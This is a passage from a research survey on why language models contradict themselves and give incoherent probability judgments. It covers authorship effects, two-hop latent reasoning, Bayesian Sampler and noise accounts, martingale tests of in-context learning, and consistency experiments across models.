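TruthfulQA, a test by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, provides some evidence for this from real models. It consists of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 percent of a model's answers were truthful. That rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave any information about the test questions, so the difference must come from the kind of author each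 one suggested. But even with the professor prompt, 42 percent of the answers were untruthful.

The account may also explain why models build on their own false statements, a behavior described in the previous section. In one of Andreas's examples, a model has just written that rutabagas are sentient. To continue plausibly, it has to predict what else someone who believes this would say.

### Contradictions that no author holds

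Disagreement among authors can explain only contradictions about things they disagree on. Nobody accepts that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother but denies that he is her son. Nor does anyone think that whether East belongs in a list of card suits depends on the order of the suits. In the case files of Salla and colleagues, the context contained all the premises and no dissenting author, yet about half of the sets of answers were inconsistent.

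Andreas also gives an example of a contradiction within one text. A version of GPT-3 was given a sentence whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and it continued that she had always made it for them when they were a child. Andreas attributes such errors to the model failing either to infer a coherent author or to write as that author would.

The account is more useful if it predicts that contradictions should be most common on disputed subjects and rarer when the context makes clear who is writing. A defender could reply that a model that contradicts itself was simulating a confused author, like those who believe both lists, but if every contradiction can be explained this way, the account no longer predicts anything.

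Developers fine-tune chatbots to answer as a single character, a helpful assistant. In the toy encyclopedia, this would be like starting every article from the average activity for A. Fine-tuning this way should remove many of the contradictions that come from switching between writers. The contradictions that remain are harder to excuse as two people disagreeing, because the same character is answering each time. Some certainly do remain, since the OpenAI models that bet against their own stated probabilities in the experiment by Pal and colleagues were all assistants of this kind.

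Choosing one character doesn't settle what that character believes. The assistant wrote none of the original documents, and fine-tuning can cover only a small share of the subjects they discuss. On everything else, the model has to combine what other people wrote, and combining coherent opinions can give an incoherent result. Suppose three authors write about Ann, Bob and Cy, each of whom is either home or out:

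| Author's view | Ann and Bob differ | Bob and Cy differ | Ann and Cy differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ann is home | yes | no | yes |
| Only Bob is home | yes | yes | no |
| Only Cy is home | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each author is coherent, but an assistant that states the majority view on each question asserts three things that can't all be true. The contradiction arises when it turns a probability of 2/3 for each claim into a plain yes. It could avoid this by stating the probabilities instead, because an average of coherent probabilities is always coherent.

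### Facts that never appear together

A model can learn incoherent beliefs even from documents that agree with each other, if each covers only a small part of the world. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia that has to describe the climate of France's capital. The page on France names the capital and the page on Paris describes its climate, but a page about a country doesn't usually describe the climate of its capital. The model may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

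The same applies to probabilities. Suppose a model has often seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C. It can still work out how A bears on C by going through each possible value of B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A).

This formula is exact if A affects C only through B, so that anyone who knows B learns nothing more about C from A.

For example, suppose a rail strike (A) tends to fill the roads (B), and full roads tend to make a driver late for work (C). There is a strike on half of all days. The roads are full on 90 percent of strike days and 20 percent of other days. The driver is late 80 percent of the time when the roads are full and 10 percent of the time when they are clear. The chance of being late on a strike day is then

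0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

On other days it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and over all days it averages 0.485.

A model could learn about strikes and roads from one set of reports, and about roads and lateness from another. If someone asks it how likely the driver is to be late during a strike, it may fall back on the overall lateness rate of 0.485, which contradicts its other beliefs. Out of 200 days, 100 have a strike, and the roads are full on 90 of those. The roads are full on 110 days altogether, and the driver is on time on only 22 of them. Even if all 22 were strike days, the driver would be late on at least 68 of the 100 strike days. No single probability distribution can fit both these counts and a figure of 0.485 for strike days, even if strikes also delay the driver in some other way.

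Prystawski and colleagues prove that chaining is less biased than a direct answer for a simple model that has seen only neighbouring variables in a chain. In their proof, training pulls every estimate towards an even guess. Estimates for neighbours remain partly accurate, but the direct estimate for a distant pair stays at the even guess because the model has never seen the two variables together. If training moved each step in the strike example a tenth of the way towards 0.5, chaining would give 0.68 and the direct answer would be 0.5, compared with a true value of 0.73.

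To test this on transformers, the researchers built ten networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, with random links that let some variables influence others. For each network, they generated a million short training texts with lines such as "X42=1". Each text covered one variable and its near neighbours, with some left out at random. The researchers also picked 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and never let both members of a pair appear in the same text. They trained a small transformer from scratch on each network's texts.

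For comparison, they trained other models on texts that either covered nearly all the variables or grouped them according to a different network. The test pairs never appeared together in these texts either. The table gives the mean squared error of direct answers about strongly related pairs that did appear together, and whether writing out intermediate variables helped with the pairs that didn't.

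| Training texts | Error on pairs seen together | Did intermediate variables help with unseen pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| True neighbours | 0.003 to 0.004 | Yes |
| Nearly all variables | 0.013 | Hardly |
| Neighbours from another network | 0.052 to 0.056 | No |

An error of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points, so the models trained on true neighbours were very accurate about pairs they had seen. They were clearly less accurate when they answered directly about unseen pairs, but they recovered much of the lost accuracy by first writing out values for the variables in between. This worked about as well when the models chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit didn't come just from writing more before answering.

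The models trained on the wrong groupings had no reliable steps to chain together, because their texts combined variables from distant parts of a network, which hardly influence each other. As in the strike example, these models' direct answers about unseen pairs were close to each variable's overall frequency. The answers of models trained on true neighbours were much further from the overall frequencies, so those models had apparently learned something about the unseen pairs as well.

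Learning from small neighbourhoods can also require less training. A model trained this way closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens when it wrote out intermediate steps. A model trained on complete texts that included the test pairs needed more than three times as much training to answer directly with the same accuracy. But when a model learns from small neighbourhoods, its answers agree only if it does the intermediate reasoning.

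Unlike disagreement among authors, this explanation covers contradictions about undisputed matters. The experiment probably exaggerates how large these contradictions are in practice, because Prystawski and colleagues chose strongly related pairs and kept the members of each pair apart. In ordinary text, closely related facts often appear together somewhere.

### Joining two separately learned facts

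The usual test for language models trained on ordinary text is a two-step question such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that he was married to Yoko Ono. If it must answer directly, it has to recall both facts before it writes anything. A model contradicts itself if it answers each part correctly but gives a different name when asked the two-step question.

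A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined the two facts, because many texts about "Imagine" also mention Yoko Ono. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

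In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by inventing facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts in a pair always appeared in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question that required both facts, with its answer, so that the models could learn how to join facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

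All four models could recall the individual facts, and they answered most two-step questions correctly when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. The two models that could be checked more closely gave the right city no higher probability than a city from another question. The facts came from a single consistent source, so disagreement among authors could not have caused the failure.

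Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It could also sometimes join an invented fact to a real one. For example, after learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes say directly who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99 percent of the time and the real one about 65 percent. It answered about 20 percent of the two-step questions correctly. If it had joined the facts whenever it knew both, it should have scored about 64 percent.

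### Why the second step fails

The order in which a model stores facts across its layers can't explain accuracy at chance level. Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so a model that stores Russ's marriage in a late layer and Hay's birthplace in an early one will find Hay's name too late to look up the city. But if facts are stored in random layers, the order should be right about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 8B to learn the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, and it still failed to combine them.

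They suspect instead that a model represents a name differently when it is about to write it and when it has just read it. The small memory used earlier to explain the reversal curse shows why this would matter. Let a stand for Russ and c for Showing. Let b stand for Hay as an answer, and b′ for Hay as part of a question. Training on the two facts stores b·aᵀ and c·b′ᵀ. Looking up Russ and passing the result straight to the second fact gives

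(c·b′ᵀ)(b·aᵀ)a = c(b′·b).

If b and b′ are orthogonal, the result is zero, even though both facts are stored perfectly. When the model writes "Hay" and reads it back, the second lookup starts from b′ and returns c.

This would explain why written reasoning works, and it resembles Wang and Sun's account of the reversal curse. It doesn't obviously explain why the model can join an invented fact to a real one, which Balesni and colleagues found surprising. One possible explanation is that the link in those questions was something real, such as Scala. The model had a lot of practice reading and writing about Scala in ordinary training, which may have brought the two representations closer together. In contrast, the model had encountered Hay, an invented person, only in fine-tuning. No experiment has yet tested this explanation.

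*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies of models' internal activity, which also found a failure between the two steps. Models often retrieved the intermediate item correctly but then did not use it in their higher layers.

### Two-step questions in newer models

Ordinary training develops this ability slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens, on one of the simplest kinds of two-step question. The context contained every fact needed for the answer. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more said who was born in the same year as whom, and a final sentence asked for a birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33 percent of the time. Only the largest transformers did better, scoring about 50 percent, which a model would get by solving a quarter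 of the questions and guessing the rest. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

The leading models do much better, including on facts they have to recall from their weights. One test includes questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Few documents are likely to connect those two facts. Without writing out their reasoning, GPT-4 answered about 10 percent of the two-step questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 34 percent on three-step questions.

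Gemini 3 Pro scored only 46 percent on two-step questions, but it did better when each question was followed by a list of the numbers from 1 to 300. The list contains no useful information, but it gives the model more tokens over which to compute. The small models studied by Prystawski and colleagues did not benefit from irrelevant text.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, can follow longer chains. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, compared with 30 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When the question described Belgrade only as the last capital city downstream on the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70 percent. It fell to 20 percent when the question also described the Danube only as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace. Sol never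 answered either of these versions correctly. These are only a few handwritten questions, but they suggest that longer chains still fail more often.

Part of the improvement may come from better prediction of text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do better without written reasoning when their original training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2026), which passes its internal activity through the same layers more than once. If it retrieves a name in a late layer on the first pass, it can still use that name on the second pass to look up a fact stored in an early layer. That would solve the problem of layer order, though the experiment with Llama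 3 8B suggests that order isn't the only obstacle.

Models have improved more slowly without written reasoning than with it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 sets of tasks covering far more than recall. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of task at which frontier models succeed half the time has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. An earlier study of software tasks with written reasoning found that this length doubled about every six months.

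These newer recall tests all use facts that the models learned in their original training. They don't show whether a current model could combine two facts it learned separately in fine-tuning, a task at which the models tested by Balesni and colleagues failed completely. Facts that developers add later, including through knowledge edits, may therefore remain harder to combine than the scores on Nobel Prizes and atomic numbers suggest.

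## Probability judgments and approximate inference

A model's answers could conflict even if everything it has learned amounts to one coherent set of probabilities. Calculating an exact probability from a large body of knowledge can take far too much computation, so the model may make a rough estimate for each question instead. If each estimate has its own error, the answers won't be consistent with one another. This hypothesis, called approximate inference, would explain many contradictions, and psychologists had already developed a detailed version of it for people.

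### Estimating a probability from a few samples

Sanborn and Chater (2017), in *The sampling brain*, describe how a network of simple units can learn to produce examples from a complicated probability distribution without storing any probabilities, and propose that brains do something similar. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, illustrate the idea with a game at a village fair. To judge your chance of knocking a coconut off its stand, you remember some throws, imagine others, and count how many succeed.

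Judgments made this way can conflict for several reasons. You probably think of different throws for each question, so the counts differ by chance. Some examples also come to mind more easily than others. People estimate that a few pages of a novel contain more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, although every word in the first group is also in the second.

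Judgments can conflict even when the samples are perfectly fair. If you remember one throw and it hit, the raw frequency of success is 100 percent, which is an absurdly confident estimate. A sensible person would combine the sample with some prior expectation. The Bayesian Sampler uses a prior called Beta(β, β), which has the same effect as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the sample. After N samples with S successes, the judgment is

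(S + β) / (N + 2β).

Let θ be the probability of the event according to the person's own knowledge. On average S is Nθ, so the average judgment is

N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β).

Suppose a person draws ten samples for each question and β is 1. Their knowledge of the local weather is coherent and gives the probabilities in the middle column.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
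| Rain | 0.3 | 4/12 = 0.333 |
| Cold without rain | 0.2 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Rain or cold, or both | 0.5 | 6/12 = 0.5 |

The first two events make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.5. The judgments add up to 0.583, and the excess of 0.083 is β/(N + 2β), or d for short. Each judgment includes one d, so the sum of the first two contains one more d than the judgment of the third. This excess doesn't come from chance, so averaging repeated answers would not remove it.

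The judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 on average, because the pull towards the middle raises one as much as it lowers the other. With three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the judgments add up to 1 + d, and with four they add up to 1 + 2d.

The prior makes the judgments less coherent but usually more accurate. For the chance of rain, the average squared error falls from 0.021 with raw frequencies to 0.016 with the prior. For very rare events, the prior makes the judgments less accurate. By Joyce's theorem, for any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set would score better still. But finding that set requires comparing the answers with each other, which someone who takes one question at a time cannot do.

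### Noise gives the same averages

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had proposed a different explanation of the same errors. In their model people simply count, but sometimes misread a memory, so that a rainy day counts as dry or a dry day as rainy. If this happens with probability d, the average judgment is

(1 − d)θ + d(1 − θ) = (1 − 2d)θ + d.

Misreading one memory in 12 gives 0.333, 0.25 and 0.5 for the three weather events, the same values the Bayesian Sampler gives with ten samples. Zhu and colleagues show that the two models give the same average judgment for any single event, and for any events joined by "and" or "or", whenever the misreading rate equals β/(N + 2β).

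The two accounts differ on conditional probabilities. Suppose 10 percent of days are frosty, 10 percent are icy and 8 percent are both, so 80 percent of frosty days are icy. In the Bayesian Sampler, a person imagines only frosty days, and with ten samples their average judgment is 9/12, or 0.75. On the noise account, a person goes through all days and picks out those they read as frosty. Of 1,200 days, 120 are frosty, and the person reads 110 of these correctly but also misreads 90 of the other 1,080 as frosty. Because nearly half of the selected days are not frosty, the judged probability of ice falls to 0.46.

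Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about pairs of closely related events, such as icy and frosty weather in England. The noise model predicts that certain combinations of conditional and simple judgments will average zero. Seven of the eight combinations tested differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian Sampler predicts. The Bayesian Sampler also best fitted the average judgments of 40 students, while the noise model best fitted those of 18. When the models were fitted to individual answers, the Bayesian Sampler did better only if people were assumed to draw few samples. In a second experiment, the noise model did better once larger samples were allowed.

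### The human pattern in language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for the same errors in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 70 billion weights, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 and half about politics and society, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. For each pair, they asked separately for the probability of each event, of both together, of either one, and of each without the other.

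They then combined the answers into eight sums that should each equal zero, such as the chance of rain, plus the chance of cold without rain, minus the chance of rain or cold. The Bayesian Sampler predicts zero when a sum has as many added terms as subtracted ones, d when it has one more added term, and 2d when it has two more. People's judgments follow this pattern, and the four models' answers broadly did too. The larger model in each family came closer to zero, but none was perfectly coherent.

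Zhu and Griffiths also put the same question to each model five times. Answers varied most when their average was near 0.5, and less near 0 and 1. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this as well, since the variance of its judgments is

Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)².

This is weak support, because answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary whatever produces them.

The pattern in the sums isn't specific to sampling either. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would get 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three kinds of sum, and any tendency to avoid extreme numbers produces a weaker version of the same pattern. Models may have learned this tendency from text written by people who have it.

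Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't separate the Bayesian Sampler from the noise model, because they did not ask for conditional probabilities, where the two models disagree. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical grounds, because predicting the next token can be rewritten as Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity if the order of the earlier tokens doesn't matter. They accept that order does matter in ordinary text and treat the assumption as a useful simplification. Even under that assumption, the argument doesn't show that a language model draws N samples, as the Bayesian Sampler does. It makes approximate Bayesian inference more plausible in general, but gives little reason to favour the Bayesian Sampler.

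### The law of total probability

A more recent experiment tests a different rule, on models that write out their reasoning. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked about something that the records did not state. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Some sources are careful and some are careless, and the model can judge which from their past reports. The right answers for one newspaper are:

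- The newspaper is careful with probability 0.258, and careless with probability 0.742.
- If it is careful, the plant will close with probability 0.114.
- If it is careless, the plant will close with probability 0.374.

The law of total probability then fixes the overall chance of closure:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. He compared a model's direct answer about closure with the value its other answers imply, and measured the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Near 50 percent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

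A gap can come from noise in the answers rather than a lasting conflict between them, so Potash asked some items in three wordings. Gaps of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, for example, would average zero and reflect noise, while gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would show a conflict that persists across wordings. His estimate of the lasting gap subtracts the noise that would remain after averaging three gaps.

| Model | Average gap | Lasting gap | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
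|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The lasting gap can exceed the average gap because it gives large gaps more weight. The lasting gap is statistically clear for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but averaging repeated answers from each model would remove most of GLM's inconsistency and leave much of Gemini's.

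Models that reasoned longer were not more coherent. The comparison between models is weak because they differ in many other ways, but Potash also compared the three wordings of a single question. None of the seven models had a smaller gap with the wording that drew more reasoning from it.

Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the right answer.

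When the records included every number needed and the problem was simple, the models calculated the answer and the gaps almost vanished. In one exception, DeepSeek had to give the probability that batteries would keep their capacity if a technician imposed slow charging on all of them, whichever production line they came from. The right answer was 0.605, but DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is 132/196, the success rate among batteries that happened to get slow charging. It calculated the wrong quantity exactly, so explaining the error doesn't require a theory of rough estimation.

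### What a sampler would do on this test

The Bayesian Sampler predicts only small violations of the law of total probability when the hidden variable has two states. With ten samples and β = 1, its average judgments for the textile plant are 0.298 that the newspaper is careful, 0.702 that it is careless, and 0.178 and 0.395 for closure in the two cases. Together these imply

0.298 × 0.178 + 0.702 × 0.395 = 0.330.

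The direct judgment is 0.339. The gap is less than one percentage point, or about 0.04 in log-odds, although the same sampler was off by 8.3 percentage points on rain and cold.

The errors nearly cancel because the two judgments about the newspaper still add up to 1. The direct answer and the combined answer therefore both contain exactly one d. What remains comes from the pull of the hidden variable towards an even chance. If z is the probability of the first state, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the event in the two states, the direct answer exceeds the combined one by

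2d(1 − 2d)(z − ½)(p₁ − p₂).

The gap is positive when the more likely state also makes the event more likely, and negative otherwise. It should therefore vary from item to item and largely cancel across a varied set. Consistent with this, Potash found that lasting gaps varied mostly by item, with no direction common to all the models. But many other kinds of error would produce the same pattern.

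The size of the gaps is a slightly better guide to whether sampling causes the incoherence. The predicted gap for the textile plant is at most 0.07 for any N and β, while the lasting gaps of Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek were around 0.3. But items with a more lopsided hidden variable allow larger gaps, so a fair comparison would need the prediction for every item. The experiment is good evidence that these models are incoherent, but weak evidence about whether sampling is the cause.

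### Three outcomes instead of two

Asking about three outcomes is a stronger test, because the sampler's probabilities for them must then add up to more than 1. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items with three possible labels each. For example, a statement may follow from a text, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did.

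The table compares Qwen3.8-27B, Jev (a model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text), and a sampler with d = 0.14, the value that fits Jev's first row. Exactly one label applies to each item, so coherent answers to the first kind of question must average 1/3, and coherent answers to the others must average 2/3.

| Question | Coherent average | Sampler, d = 0.14 | Jev | Qwen, next-token probabilities |
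|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.238 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.674 | 0.498 |
| Is it Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.435 |

The probabilities Jev gives separately for X, Y and Z add up to 1.14 on average. The sampler then correctly predicts Jev's answers to "Is it Y or Z?" but not to "Is it not X?", although the two questions mean the same thing.

Other features of Jev's answers rule out the simple sampler, so something other than a few fresh samples and a fixed prior must be pulling Jev's averages towards the middle. The sampler's lowest possible answer is d, which it gives when none of its samples succeeds. Here d is 0.14, yet some of Jev's answers are as low as 0.01. If β is 1, this d also implies about five samples per question, so one more or one fewer success would change an answer by 0.14. Jev's answers to identical questions differed by only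 0.012 on average.

Qwen's next-token probabilities err in the opposite direction. Its three answers add up to only 0.71, and it answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A sampler could produce similar results if its prior leaned towards "no". Adding four imaginary failures and no successes to ten samples multiplies every probability by 10/14, which gives averages of 0.24, 0.48 and 0.48, fairly close to Qwen's. But when Li and colleagues had the same Qwen model write its probabilities down, a statement and its negation added up to slightly more than 1. The prior would therefore have to change with the way researchers read the answer, and it explains very little if they can adjust it after seeing the results.

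GPT-5 fits the sampler no better. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) repeated with GPT-5 an experiment in which Americans judged Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning various states before the 2020 election. Any two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities should sum to 1. A sampler with ten samples should give a total of 14/12, or about 1.17. GPT-5's totals differed from 1 by only 0.001 on average. The human participants' totals differed from 1 by an average of 1.25, which is more than a sampler with a symmetric prior would produce on average, however few samples it drew.

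Yet GPT-5 made some of the errors the sampler was meant to explain. In 18.8 percent of its judgments about two events together, it rated the combination as more probable than one of its parts, compared with 58.5 percent for people. A sampler makes this error if it draws fewer samples for complicated questions. With ten samples for ice and five for ice and frost together, its average judgments in the earlier example are 0.17 for ice and 0.20 for both. But the same sampler would also raise the total for the four combinations to 1.29, and GPT-5's totals were not raised in this way.

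This evidence is weaker because GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers and may have adjusted some of its answers for the four combinations to make them add up. Asking each question in a separate conversation would be a fairer test.

### Predicting a coin from its own flips

Other researchers skip the sampling procedure and test whether models follow Bayes' rule when they learn from examples in a prompt. For example, suppose every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at the start, and the first three flips are heads, heads and tails. A Bayesian then gives heads on the next flip a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.6.

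Now the Bayesian imagines the fourth flip before predicting the fifth. With probability 0.6 the imagined flip is heads, which would raise the estimate to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it is tails, which would lower it to 3/6. The average is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

Imagining a flip provides no information about the coin, so it leaves the average prediction where it was. This is the martingale property. It applies the rule from the section on conversations, that the average belief afterwards must equal the belief before, to a series of similar observations. For every later flip k,

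P(next flip is heads | flips so far) = P(k-th flip from now is heads | flips so far).

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) explain why a violation could matter in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using the example of a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial. The company has a model generate results for the other 50 to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's predictions drift as its generated results are added to its input, the decision depends on made-up data.

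Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. In the coin experiment, each model saw 50 flips and then repeatedly generated either 25 or 100 more. The researchers checked whether the average stayed constant, within the variation a true Bayesian would produce. It mostly did over 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more common over 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple task about symptoms and disease. A later study, *From Drift to Coherence*, reports that such drift can settle after several answers.

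Falck and colleagues take into account that a language model can only approximate Bayesian learning. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going off course at each flip, it will do so at least once in 22 percent of 25-flip sequences and 63 percent of 100-flip sequences, so they discard outliers and give more weight to short sequences. Their conclusion that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian is convincing for exact inference in these tasks.

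A model that writes one token at a time always has a coherent probability distribution over whole texts, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens. The violations show that this distribution doesn't treat all flips as interchangeable, so the models were not reasoning correctly about a coin with a fixed bias. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was changing over time might also produce a drift.

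### How close the approximation is

The order of the flips should not matter to someone learning about a fixed coin, but it changes a transformer's predictions. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much it costs. They score a model by the probability it gave to what came next. Its extra cost compared with a Bayesian is the average of

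log₂(b / q),

where b is the Bayesian's probability for the next symbol and q is the model's, if the symbols really occur as often as the Bayesian expects. After 256 symbols, each 0 or 1, the cost for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per prediction. On average its probabilities were about 4 percentage points from the Bayesian ones.

That is close, but the test is easy, because after 256 symbols the share of 1s alone would be within 0.2 points of the Bayesian prediction. Short sequences are more informative because counting and Bayesian inference give different predictions for them. On those sequences, the model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones.

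When models depart from Bayes' rule, the cause may be their prior beliefs. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often expect a coin to be biased before they see any flips, but then update in a broadly Bayesian way. *BayesBench* (2026) found that errors over 100 flips differed by model size. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, as they would under a strong prior centred there. Such a prior can't explain the errors of larger models, which often became overconfident and moved towards 0 or 1.

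### What would count against each claim

The claim that language models perform exact Bayesian inference is the easiest to refute, because one reliable violation is enough. Falck and colleagues refuted it for the models and tasks they tested. Potash found lasting gaps that also refute it for some models of late 2026, on questions where the model has to infer the hidden fact.

The claim that models perform approximate inference is much harder to test. Every set of answers differs from a coherent set by some amount, so one can always call the difference an approximation error. The claim is testable only if researchers determine the underlying probabilities independently, for instance from a separate group of questions, and specify when the errors should shrink. An obvious prediction is that more computation should make answers more coherent. Potash's comparison of wordings counts against it,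 but only slightly, because models may use extra reasoning tokens to recheck a calculation instead of drawing more samples.

The reversal curse is a more serious difficulty for the sampling explanation. A coherent distribution gives the same probability to Mary Lee Pfeiffer being Tom Cruise's mother and to him being her son, so judgments based on fair samples from it would be the same on average, even with few samples. When a model answers one question reliably and the other no better than chance, the simplest explanation is that it never learned a distribution containing both. The same applies to related facts learned from separate documents, which a model may connect only by writing out the steps between them.

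A defender could reply that samples are usually biased. If a question about the mother prompts different examples than a question about the son, the two judgments will differ, much as they do for words ending in "ing". If this is right, a longer search should close the gap. Chaudhry and colleagues found something like this when a model searched through names and checked each one, though the search worked by recalling facts in the direction the model had learned them.

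The Bayesian Sampler is the easiest of these proposals to test, because N and β determine so many of its predictions. In a good experiment, researchers would ask a model, in separate conversations, about an event and its opposite, about three exclusive outcomes, and about conditional probabilities for closely related events. They would repeat each question many times and avoid anything the model could calculate exactly. The same d should then account for every total, no answer should be lower than d, and the scatter of repeated answers should match the number of samples that d implies. A model that failed this test might still be using another approximation. Sanborn and Chater point out that approximating a distribution that has several peaks with one that has a single peak might produce the same errors without sampling.

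## Whether larger models and written reasoning are more coherent

Larger and more capable models contradict themselves less on most consistency tests, and written reasoning usually reduces the contradictions further. Part of this improvement comes from answering more questions correctly, because two correct answers to the same question always agree. On a few tests, consistency stays the same or even declines as models get larger, but these tests measure different things from the ones that show improvement.

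### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

The strongest evidence that coherence rises with capability comes from Smolin and Wilder, who tested whether a single degree of belief can account for many answers about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- people from a US health survey, who may have chronic kidney disease;
- moments in games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf;
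- social science experiments, where the model predicts which of two conditions gave the higher average result.

Nine models answered 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked for a probability: as a number, on a five-point scale, or as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a direct question, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 presented four decisions in three ways each. For one decision, the first prompt instructed the model to screen anyone with at least a 20 percent chance of the disease. The second described missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. If z is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4z > 1 − z, or z > 0.2, so all three prompts call for the same choice.

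Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one number z, the model's degree of belief about the case, lies behind all 16 answers. For each decision, the probability of acting rises with z:

log(P(act) / (1 − P(act))) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0.

They estimated α and β for each decision from some of the cases. On held-out cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from the decisions.

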